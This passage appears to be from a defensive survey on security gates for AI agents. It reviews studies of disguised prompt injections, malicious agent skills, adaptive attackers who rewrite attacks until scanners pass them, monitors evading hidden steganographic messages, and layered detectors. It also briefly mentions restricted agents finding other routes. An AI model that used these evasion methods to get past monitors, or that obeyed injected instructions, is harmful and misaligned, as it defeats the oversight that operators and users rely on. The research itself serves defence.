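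Their own detector used both the text and features of the page's construction. It missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Part of its advantage probably came from training on files from the same generator as the test files. Construction features alone were not enough. The better of two learned models that used only those features reached an F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector.

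### Counting the disguises

Suppose the gate's author knows eleven ways to transform a text, including Base64, reversal and the 13-place letter shift. An attacker can apply one of them, or chain two or three. If the order matters and the attacker may repeat a transform, the number of chains is

11 + 11² + 11³ = 11 + 121 + 1,331 = 1,463.

This count overstates the number of different results, because reversing a text twice restores it. It also leaves out some chains, because letters can be shifted by any of 25 distances. Counting each distance as a separate transform gives 35 transforms and 44,135 chains.

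The shop's corpus of 600 attacks is too small to include an example of each of the 1,463 chains. The gate can still undo every chain with eleven decoders, applied up to three times, because it can remove one layer at a time. This works only if it has a decoder for every layer. With ten of the eleven decoders, it can undo 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 chains. The other 353, or 24% of the total, include the missing transform, so the gate can't fully decode them.

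Trying more decoders also increases the risk of false alarms. Some encodings are easy to recognise, but nothing marks a text as reversed or letter-shifted, so the gate has to try each possible decoding and inspect the result. Suppose each wrong decoding of a harmless note has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a detector, independently of the others. Trying all 1,463 chains would then raise a false alarm on about 14% of harmless notes. A gate can reduce this by discarding results that don't look like language or code, but that filter can make mistakes too.

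### A census of eleven disguises

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) measures how well a tool of the same name handles disguises that its rules cover and disguises that they don't. The tool redacts secrets, personal data and planted instructions in the text of a shared screen before an AI assistant receives it. Unlike a gate, it doesn't allow or block actions, but it also has to recognise disguised content.

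Negi and Beshane first tried the complete system on eleven scenarios, three of which involved a disguise. It produced the intended outcome in all eleven. They treat this only as a consistency check because they wrote the scenarios, the expected outcomes and the rules themselves.

They then wrote a program that generated 9,600 cases. Each case contains a known item, such as a card number, an access credential or an instruction to the assistant, disguised by one of eleven methods and placed in harmless text. They declared in advance that the tool's rules covered three of the methods, partly covered two and did not cover the other six. A separate program then tried to recover each item from the tool's output, and counted it as exposed if an unbroken stretch of at least 70% of it survived.

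The comparison tools were Microsoft's Presidio, an established tool for finding personal data, and a simple pattern matcher that does not undo disguises. Presidio was slow, so the direct comparison uses 2,400 of the 9,600 cases. The percentages give recall, here the share of items that each tool removed.

| Declared coverage | PerceptFence, all 9,600 cases | PerceptFence, 2,400 cases | Presidio, same 2,400 | Simple patterns, same 2,400 |
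|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (3 methods) | 64.6% | 63.5% | 29.4% | 20.1% |
| Partly covered (2 methods) | 56.5% | 56.9% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Not covered (6 methods) | 15.0% | 15.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
| All methods | 39.8% | 39.8% | 26.0% | 14.0% |

The drop from about 64% to 15% shows how much PerceptFence depends on having a rule for the disguise. Even with a rule, it left more than a third of the items exposed. For example, it removed only 52.6% of the items disguised with invisible zero-width characters. A list of the disguises a gate "supports" may therefore include some whose rules fail on many variants.

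The six uncovered methods also differ from one another:

| Disguise with no matching rule | PerceptFence | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Digits in place of similar letters | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Characters that change text direction | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| Hexadecimal character codes | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 13-place letter shift | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Instruction wrapped in harmless text | 91.7% | 0.0% |

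PerceptFence did well on wrapped instructions because an existing rule recognised the original instruction, which the wrapping left intact. Excluding wrapped instructions, its recall on disguises it did not cover was 11.0%, against Presidio's 25.2%. Its 37.5% recall on shifted letters probably also reflects luck, since shifting letters doesn't change the digits of a card number or the @ sign in an email address.

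The two tools mainly differ in the mechanisms they contain. Presidio is not meant to catch access credentials or instructions aimed at an AI, and it is not claimed to rejoin deliberately separated digits. PerceptFence removed 82.8% of the separated-digit items, while Presidio removed 18.3%. Presidio matched or beat PerceptFence on every uncovered method except wrapped instructions. Negi and Beshane attribute this to broader decoders.

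An error in the generator shows how much a score can depend on the way a tester implements a disguise. The program first placed the direction-changing characters around each item instead of between its letters, which left the item intact, and PerceptFence scored 100%. Once the error was fixed, the score on the same method fell to 8.7%. Both tests would have looked the same in a report that only named the method.

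Negi and Beshane also sent all 9,600 cases through the full system, which adds a policy stage, a control on what the assistant remembers and a filter on its answers. Overall recall stayed at 39.8% and did not change in any of the three coverage groups. The added stages stopped none of the disguised items the redactor had missed.

The overall 39.8% depends on how many uncovered methods the authors chose to include, so it should not be taken as an estimate of how the tool would perform in use. They also wrote the disguise templates, the redactor and the scoring program. All the text was synthetic and in English. The generator never adjusted a disguise after a failure, and the authors expect an attacker who did so to lower recall further.

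### When canonicalisation works

Canonicalisation can make a large difference against disguises the gate's author anticipated. On Yang's second corpus for AgentTrust, switching off the normaliser more than doubled the miss rate. Hu and Wang tested how much of this benefit remains when a defender must find the right decoding without help.

In Hu and Wang's experiment, three agents each contributed a harmless-looking fragment of a report, and a final agent assembled the fragments and ran the program hidden in them. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 58% of runs with the one Llama model, 78% with the smallest of three Qwen models, and every run with the two larger Qwen models. Hu and Wang then gave monitors different views of the same 50 attacks on one of the larger Qwen models, with each monitor set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless traffic.

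| What the monitor could inspect | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each fragment separately | 0 |
| All the fragments, without decoding | 0 |
| All the fragments, after common decoders | 0 |
| All the fragments, with a language model guessing the decoding | 6 |
| All the fragments, with a trained injection detector | 10 |
| The assembled program, decoded with the correct encoding family | 50 |

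A second published encoding gave the same result. Monitors without the decoder blocked none of 50 attacks, and the monitor with it blocked all 50. The samples are small, so the paper's 95% upper bound on the attack success rate after 50 blocked attacks is 7.1%, but the difference between 0 and 50 is far too large to be chance.

Hu and Wang describe the fully informed monitor as a diagnostic ceiling, not a deployable defence, because they gave it the encoding family in advance. An operator facing an unseen family would not have that information. Common decoders failed because the attack turned the program into ordinary-looking words instead of using a standard encoding. The language model that guessed at decodings did little better, partly because it also produced code-like guesses from harmless traffic, which made attacks hard to distinguish from that traffic.

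A gate's canonical form must also match what the receiving program does with the content. Zabolotnii's gate let through several faults, including the path with unusual Unicode characters, which normalisation had turned into a path inside the permitted folders. If the file system keeps the original characters, such a gate approves one location and the agent writes to another. Because normalisation itself causes this miss, adding more rewriting rules without checking how the receiving program behaves could make the gate worse.

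Unfamiliar encodings can arise without an attacker. In a later test of PerceptFence, Negi and Beshane displayed synthetic screens in a browser and read them with text-recognition software. The software turned the hyphens around the heading of some private keys into long dashes. A rule that expected hyphens then missed 9 of 26 key lines, although the words of the heading were readable.

### Attacks with nothing to decode

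An unseen attack family may involve no disguise. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that inspects agent skills without running them. The scanner scores suspicious code patterns, statistically unusual text, the path of sensitive data through a script, odd combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and what its code does. The test set had 266 malicious skills of 16 types, most of them made by inserting an attack into a real skill.

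The scanner caught 93% of the skills that stole data and 93% of those that hid a payload inside other content. It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files or permissions on the user's machine, because those skills used commands that also appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. If the scanner had flagged every deletion, it would also have flagged many harmless skills.

The scanner also missed 7 of 12 skills that tried to manipulate the agent with natural-language instructions. It caught the other five only because they also contained blocks of code. A sentence telling the agent that a project is obsolete and that it should delete the folder contains nothing unusual for a code scanner to find.

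For the furniture shop, the equivalent would be a returns skill that deletes old order records to keep the system tidy. That is useful if the shop asked for it and destructive if the shop still needs the records. Even if the gate decodes every word correctly, it can't determine which is true, because decoding doesn't reveal what the shop wants done with its records.

The counts are small. If the 11 destructive skills were random draws from a larger class, a scanner that caught up to 24% of that class would still have at least a 5% chance of missing all 11. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their synthetic attacks may be easier to detect than a determined attacker's. But their explanation does not depend on the exact rate, because the scanner cannot distinguish an ordinary deletion command in one kind of skill from the same command in the other.

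In this test, some elaborate disguises made attacks easier to catch because concealed payloads left statistical traces that plain commands did not. But this was not a general rule, as the scanner caught only 45% of the skills with an ordinary encoded payload.

Malicious skills found in public registries also relied much more on plain language than on disguised code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified 632 harmful features in its 157 confirmed malicious skills. Only 15 of those features (2.4%) were obfuscated code, and they appeared in 13 to 15 of the skills (8% to 10%). Including instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters raises the number to 25 skills (16%). The skill's main instruction file, which is written mostly in natural language, contained 84% of the harmful features.

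These shares may understate how often attackers use disguises. The researchers selected skills that matched known suspicious patterns, then watched them run for up to a minute. A skill disguised well enough to match no pattern would have stayed among the 94,093 classed as probably benign. A single actor also produced 54% of the confirmed skills, so the figures partly reflect that actor's habits.

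The registries did little or no vetting when the researchers collected the skills in January 2026, and an installed skill typically had all of the user's permissions. Attackers therefore had little reason to disguise anything. The proportion of disguised skills could rise as more registries introduce scanners. But a corpus of mostly Base64 and altered letters would have tested the gates of early 2026 against a minority of the methods attackers were known to use.

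### How different were the held-out attacks?

Some detectors do very well on attacks that their developers kept out of training. The best result comes from AdvGuard (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*), which protects the hidden instructions of a language-model application from users who try to extract them through questions. The researchers repeatedly left one family of attacks out of training and tested the detector on that family. On average it caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms.

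AdvGuard first checks each question on its own for signs of an extraction attempt, then links it to the most similar earlier question in the same session if the two are similar enough. If a group of linked questions shows unusually strong similarity, a second model classifies the group from the pattern and strength of the links. Because this model doesn't use the wording of the questions directly, it can recognise a new extraction method if the attacker still asks a series of closely related questions.

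That probably explains much of the success on unseen families. The methods were new to the detector, but they may have left the same kind of evidence as the methods it was trained on. Nayan and colleagues note that an attack over several turns need not consist of similar questions, and that a direct attack may succeed in a single turn. AdvGuard also does not cover instructions that arrive only in documents or tool results, or attackers who split their questions among several accounts. Its result is strong evidence that a detector can generalise within one class of attack, but little evidence of how well one would protect an agent that reads hostile instructions in an email.

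PerceptFence gives a more direct comparison, because Negi and Beshane tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar material. In the rendered-screen experiment, they wrote four new groups of rules using five screen layouts, froze the tool and tested it on new screens. It removed 97.4% of the sensitive items on three layouts they had not used in development, and 87.5% on the familiar layouts with new contents. These percentages exclude items that the text-recognition software had already made unreadable.

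The new layouts changed where an item appeared, but access keys and similar secrets kept the public formats that the new rules described. The same rules helped far less against disguises, raising overall recall on the 2,400 comparison cases from 39.8% to 41.9%. A developer could truthfully report either result as performance on unseen material.

The tool scored high on new layouts, but it also removed 23.7% of the harmless terms that the assistant needed for its task. In one type of screen, it always deleted the address of the server that the engineer was trying to fix.

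Even a test on unseen files may contain nothing new about the attack. In the PDF benchmark, Thienpreecha and Subramanian kept all versions of a document on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the test documents were new to the model. A simple model based on word frequencies still scored perfectly on them. It had partly learned to recognise artificial marker words that the generator had put in both the training and test documents.

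Their main detector did not receive those markers. On the ordinary test set, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless twin in all 973 pairs. When the researchers withheld the family of attacks that spell out their message as an acrostic, it scored the injected file higher in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. It did well on several other withheld families, so the size of the drop depended on which family was missing.

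Hu and Wang found a similar limit with a monitor that learned only from harmless traffic and looked for program structure in the assembled fragments. They measured the probability that the monitor would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless item, which is 0.5 for guessing. The monitor averaged 0.874 on encoding families absent from its development data. Its score fell to 0.406 when the hidden content was a harmful instruction in natural language instead of code. It fell to 0.090 when the harmless traffic contained real programs, because those programs looked more like code than the attack's scattered fragments did.

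## What does an attacker gain by adapting to the gate's verdicts?

An attacker who can see how the gate treated one attempt can use that result to write the next. In published tests, such attackers have raised their success rate from near zero to between about 8% and more than 90%. The gain depends on how many attempts they get, what the gate reveals, and whether they can change what it inspects and still cause the intended harm.

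### The loop

An adaptive attacker proposes an attack, observes what the gate does with it, scores how close it came to success, revises it, and repeats the process. Suppose a dishonest customer of the furniture shop emails to request a refund to an unfamiliar account. The gate blocks the request, and the customer is told that the shop can't process it. The customer rewrites the email and tries again. If the second refusal takes a day longer to arrive, the customer may guess that a person reviewed the request and that the new wording came closer to succeeding.

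After a block, the attacker can vary the attack within its family, for example by shifting letters a different distance, or move to another family, for example by giving up disguise and writing a polite request.

A block helps the attacker choose between trying another variant of the same disguise and switching to a new family of disguises, because a gate that recognises one variant will usually recognise others. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the gate has a rule for any given family. The gate blocks 95% of a family's variants if it has a rule and 20% if it doesn't, so an untried family offers a 42.5% chance of success. One block raises the probability that the gate has a rule for that family to 83% and lowers the next variant's chance of getting through to 18%. A second block lowers that chance to 8%, while an untried family still offers 42.5%.

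If the attacker learns which feature caused the block, changing that feature may take less work than building a new attack. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can replay it.

The party that adapts can be the agent itself. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which a restricted agent found another route.

### Knowledge, scores and attempts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs, and the other two levels differ in whether the model's numerical scores come back with the answer. A skill author who can download the registry's scanner has nearly white-box access, and a customer who learns only whether the refund arrived has the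 least access.

Scores help an attacker because they show partial progress. Suppose that getting past a gate depends on ten choices of wording, each with two options, and only one combination works. An attacker who sees only "allow" or "block" may have to try all 1,024 combinations, and needs about 512 attempts on average. If the gate also shows a suspicion score that falls with every correct choice, the attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that lower the score, and finish within 11 attempts. Real detectors are less regular than this, but showing a score still gives an attacker more information than showing only the verdict.

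Knowing a defence's design also helps an attacker, though sometimes less than expected. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON treats the incoming content as their cause. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design and 95% of the time with full information.

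More attempts help an attacker even against the strongest current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on the most robust model in its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacking model was more capable. Attackers did better with a database of strategies that they updated during the test, because they could use what worked on one task against the next. A shop may therefore face an attacker who has already practised on other shops.

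### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve published defences. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, the reported attack success rate was near zero. Some protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model produce forbidden material.

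For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they expected to work best. The gradient method calculates which changes to the text should help the attack. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. The search method keeps the more promising attacks and uses a language model to alter them. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

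| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
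| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |

Fixed attacks had made these defenses look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The four detectors are the closest equivalents of a security gate. Three are small language classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. It got past PIGuard less often than the others, but still most of the time. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many legitimate notes.

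The percentages measure how often a long search eventually succeeded, so they don't give the chance that one hostile email will get through. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They also warn against using these figures to rank the defences, since the tests differed between defences.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human testers collectively in 100%. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find, so a person may still get past a gate that withstands an automated search. The human figure pools the efforts of many testers, and a typical tester might not do better than the program.

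### What later tests confirm

Later work confirms that adaptation raises attack success, though often by less. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed and best adaptive attacks on each of several defences. Average success rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points when it ran on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, yet adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

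That is well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against the same three defences. The two tests used different models and attack programs, so the difference could come from a weaker search rather than a stronger defence. An adaptive test can only show that attackers can do at least this well, because a better attacker may exist.

Developers who test their own defences tend to have less incentive to find that better attacker. *MINE* (2026) proposes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and reports a test against an attacker who knew the filter's algorithm and settings. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one collection and 23.2% of the time on a collection of longer documents. However, the filter's designers wrote the attack and ran it as a fixed set of poisoned documents, so they never revised it in response to the filter's verdicts.

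*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more persistent attacker, a language-model agent that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

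The rule of three doesn't apply to those 15,000 clean attacks, because one program generated them all. The filter's task was also narrow. Checking a response for a secret is easier than deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. Policies that limit an agent's actions need their own adaptive tests, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for them.

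### One round or fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what attackers gain from extra turns. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker sees each response and can change its approach between rounds, while the defender starts every round with no memory of the last. Each of three attacking models faced each of three defending models five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

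The attackers succeeded within the first round in 0% to 1% of contests, and within 15 rounds in 7.9% to 16.8%. Jain and colleagues give 8.3% to 19.0% for the same comparison in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In both versions, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

Some of this increase may come from repetition alone. If each round independently had a 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would produce at least one success in 14% of contests, or 7% at a 0.5% chance, even if the attacker learned nothing. We therefore can't tell from the two headline numbers how much the attackers gained by reading the responses. Jain and colleagues also ran controls on history and the defender's state, and comparisons of this kind can separate learning from repetition. The total increase matters more to the shop than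 its cause, since a real attacker can both learn and retry. A gate that keeps a record of earlier denials could limit both learning and retrying.

Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times as many contests, so they found fewer per contest than the best model did. The models found different weaknesses, so a developer who tests a gate with only one attacking model will miss some of them.

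Success rates also varied widely between scenarios. In the conference version, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of all contests and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%. In one scenario, however, they beat Opus in 60% of contests (95% interval 36% to 80%) and GPT-5.4 in 7% (1% to 30%). As with attack families, the average understates the risk from an attacker who has found a scenario where the model is weak.

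Small changes to the defence helped somewhat. On six scenarios, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph about provenance (where information comes from). Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 (41%) to 70 of 270 (26%), though the effect varied between tasks.

### Rewriting a skill until the scanner passes it

Someone who publishes a malicious skill can take their time revising it. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tested how well scanners handle such revisions. Most scanners are static, meaning they inspect a skill's files without running them. Lan and Xiao's method, also called Runtime Skill Audit, runs the skill and monitors what the agent does.

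The audit would first identify which tools and data the shop's returns skill could access. It would then write a plausible task, such as processing a return, and set up an isolated environment with fake credentials and order files. It would run the agent there and evaluate the record of its actions. On 100 skills, half of them malicious, the audit caught 88% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. The most accurate static scanner caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%.

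Lan and Xiao then let an automated attacker revise 20 malicious skills over several rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote four new versions of every skill, keeping its apparent purpose and its hidden goal. Static scanners scored the versions, and the attacker began the next round with the one they rated least suspicious.

| Detector | Caught at the start, of 20 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
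| OpenClaw Skill Scanner (static) | 20 | 0 after one round |
| Aguara (static) | 20 | 0 after two rounds |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 19 to 20 | 19 to 20 in every round |

The two static scanners caught all 20 of these skills at the start, compared with 70% and 64% of the full set. After one or two rounds of rewriting, they caught none, so their perfect score on the known skills did not predict how they would perform on rewritten versions.

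Lan and Xiao say the audit is stable because a malicious skill must at some point do something harmful. An attacker can move an instruction to another file or describe it in less suspicious language, but a skill that steals credentials still has to access them.

However, the test was much easier for the audit than for the static scanners, because the attacker chose versions that evaded the scanners and never received feedback from the audit. The result shows that the audit can catch attacks adapted to other detectors. An attacker who adapted to the audit itself might try to make a skill behave well whenever an audit seems likely. Lan and Xiao acknowledge that inputs or conditions outside their test tasks could trigger harm that the audit would miss.

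### Detectors that lose less

Other detectors decline more gradually. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) used language models to insert attacks into 17 official Anthropic skills. Each attack combined misleading instructions with code that looked harmless on its own. If a scanner detected the attack, the attacking model received the findings and wrote a less conspicuous version, up to a total of five versions. The table gives the detection rates of scanners based on language models.

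| Model that wrote the attacks | Detected in the first version | Detected after one revision | Change in the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.3% | 27.1% | 58.7% to 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.1% | 73.0% | 15.9% to 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 7.9% to 14.5% |

In the last row, the miss rate nearly doubled, which matters to an attacker because missed attacks get through the gate. Detection fell by less than seven percentage points, which seems small compared with the collapse that Lan and Xiao recorded.

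These scanners probably held up better because a language model can compare a skill's stated purpose with what its files would do. The attacking models had also received one rule-based scanner's published list of patterns to avoid, and that scanner caught only 2% to 8% of the final attacks. Kim and colleagues treat this as its performance against a well-informed attacker and expect it to do better against a typical one.

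More revision did not always help the attacker. In later rounds, detection sometimes levelled off or partly recovered, though it never returned to its initial level. Kim and colleagues suspect that accumulated feedback made the attacking model's instructions long and unfocused. The attacking models also began refusing to improve the attacks. By the last round, GPT-5.4-mini refused in 43% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 9%, and the researchers then kept the previous version. An attacker using a model with fewer restrictions would not face these refusals, so the levelling off may be partly due to the attacking models and not only to the scanners.

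*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill and works after installation. It has the agent compare each risky action with the user's task, then go ahead, choose a narrower action or ask for confirmation. With the model GLM-5 running the agent, SkillSonar reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 48.2% to 10.4%. On two families of risk excluded from its training, it reduced the success rate from 60.6% to 11.5%.

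The attacker then revised its malicious skills against the finished SkillSonar guard. After three rounds, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% without the guard. SkillSonar had stopped about four-fifths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped only about half of the adapted ones. The comparison is rough because the success rates without the guard differed between the two tests. Even so, the guard was still useful against adapted attacks, though less so than an operator would have expected from its results on fixed ones.

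### Staying in a family or moving

*StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) directly compares attackers who stay within one family of methods with attackers who switch families. The attacker hides a secret message in a language model's outgoing answer, and an accomplice who knows the method tries to recover it. One family encodes the message in the model's choices among likely next words, and the other encodes it by swapping words for synonyms. A detector flags suspicious answers, and another model rewords them to destroy any hidden message.

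The researchers ran 48 answers through four rounds, starting half of them in each of the two families. The attacker learned after each round whether the complete message had survived.

| Attacker's rule | Messages recovered in the first round, of 48 | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same attack | 6 | 6 |
| After a failure, vary it within the family | 6 | 7 |
| After a failure, move to the other family | 6 | 12 |

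All 24 attempts that began with the likely-word method failed. When the attacker switched these to synonyms, six more messages survived. Switching the 18 failed synonym attempts to the likely-word method gained nothing. With only two families, an attacker who fails with one can only switch to the other, which is not necessarily weaker.

The synonym method worked better for the attacker because the detector often missed it. In a separate test with a strict limit on false alarms, the detector flagged 51 of 104 messages that used the likely-word method but only one of 104 that used synonyms. Rewording every answer would have destroyed 103 of those 104 synonym messages, but the system rarely used rewording. The four-round test used a more sensitive setting, which reworded a third of the harmless answers and still let the 12 messages through.

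The experiment illustrates migration but does not measure it well. Moving beat repeating for only six of the 48 answers, and the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The attacker chose from a fixed catalogue that had only one synonym variant for 28 answers, so an attacker who stayed in that family often had nothing new to try. The experiment used hidden outgoing messages, which differ from hostile instructions in incoming email, so its figures cannot be used as rates for an agent's gate.

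### What adaptation costs the attacker

The number of queries an attacker needs in order to adapt varies enormously. Nasr and colleagues cite a gradient method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one short string. Attackers based on language models can need far fewer. In the test with hundreds of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Against some targets, however, a small number of queries achieves little. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* also describes a trial in which an attacker limited to 25 queries found successful injections in only 6 of 80 cases.

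A limit on attempts makes it harder for an attacker to keep querying the gate. If the shop allows three refund requests per account, an attacker who needs 150 attempts needs 50 accounts. If each request must also refer to a real order, the attacker has to buy a piece of furniture with each account.

Each failed attempt also risks exposing the attacker. Suppose each blocked request has a 2% chance of alerting the shop's staff to a campaign, independently of the others. The attacker then has an 82% chance of going unnoticed after ten blocks, but only a 5% chance after 150. This protection depends on someone reading the log and connecting requests that may come from different accounts.

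An attacker who can practise elsewhere avoids both drawbacks. Anyone can download an open-source scanner, revise a skill against it in private, and submit only the version that passes, so the registry never receives the failed ones. Practice is less useful when the private copy differs from the real gate. The shop's own rules about orders and accounts are harder to copy than a scanner that thousands of people use.

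To be useful to the attacker, a revision must also still cause harm. If 30% of an attacker's rewrites pass the gate and 20% of those still make the agent misbehave, only 6% are useful. Tests that measure only detection don't check whether the attack still works. Kim and colleagues scanned their modified skills without running them, so their results show evasion but not harm. Lan and Xiao ran theirs, but the audit counted a skill as caught if it revealed a harmful branch, even when the agent refused to follow it. In one of their examples, the agent recognised the theft after reading the script and declined to run it.

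Adapting is hardest for an attacker when the gate checks the part of the attack that does the damage. The dishonest customer can reword the request, but the refund still has to go to an account that the customer controls.

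## Does stacking different detectors close the gap?

A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and err independently, an attack gets past both 1% of the time. A third such detector would reduce that to 0.1%. Developers often justify layered defences by multiplying miss rates in this way.

*CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, estimates that an attack spread over a conversation would get past four of the layers with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. It multiplies these to get a 0.045% chance that the attack gets past all four. That figure holds only if each layer's chance of missing an attack doesn't depend on whether the other layers missed it. If the misses overlapped completely, the combined rate would be 5%, the same as for the best layer alone and about 110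 times the estimate. *CivicShield* warns that layers which interpret meaning tend to fail on the same attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends "multiple independent controls", but controls that differ in design can still miss the same attacks, so their independence has to be measured.

### One rule layer and four judges

In *Evaluate the Stack*, Yang measured how far stacking detectors closes the gap for action gates. The test used 1,119 labelled actions from three corpora, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were model judges that read the same text. Yang counted how many of the 560 actions got past each layer and each combination of layers. The rates below count "review" as a catch.

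| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and the Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The Opus judge alone missed 59 actions. Adding the rules reduced that to 7, while adding the Haiku judge instead reduced it to 29, even though Haiku was more accurate than the rules.

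Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation between correlation and joint misses. For two detectors that inspect the same input and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplying the miss rates amounts to assuming that ρ is zero. For the two judges, Yang's counts give a ρ of about 0.43, which adds 4.1 percentage points to the predicted 1.1%. For the rules and the Opus judge, ρ is about −0.02.

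### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

For two detectors, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The formula gives n, the number of independent detectors with that mean miss rate that would together miss as much as the real stack. For the rules and the Opus judge, the geometric mean is 11.9% and n is −4.38/−2.13, or 2.06. For the two judges, n is −2.96/−2.25, or 1.32, so the second judge counted as about a third of an independent detector.

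The lowest possible value of n is often above 1. Two detectors can't jointly miss more attacks than the better one misses alone, so n is at least the logarithm of the smaller miss rate divided by the logarithm of the two rates' geometric mean. With equal miss rates, this floor is exactly 1. For the rules and the Opus judge it is 1.06, so their n of 2.06 is informative. But Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the attacks. Paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, it has a floor of 1.87. This pair would seem worth almost two layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed.

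Pairing a judge with the rules gave 1.80 to 2.13 layers, while pairing two judges gave 1.21 to 1.57. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. A planned test failed to show that their correlation was close enough to zero, mostly because there were too few attacks that both missed.

The rules looked less independent on another team's cases. Yang ran them with three judges on 558 risky code snippets from a public benchmark, and every layer missed more than half. On a scale from 0 at the floor to 1 at independence, with "review" counted as a miss, the pairs that included the rules scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own corpora. They were still more independent than pairs of judges, which scored between 0.11 and 0.19, but the near-perfect multiplication in the table above can't be expected to hold everywhere.

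### Why judges miss the same attacks

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three corpora, and its pairs with the Anthropic and OpenAI judges came to between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

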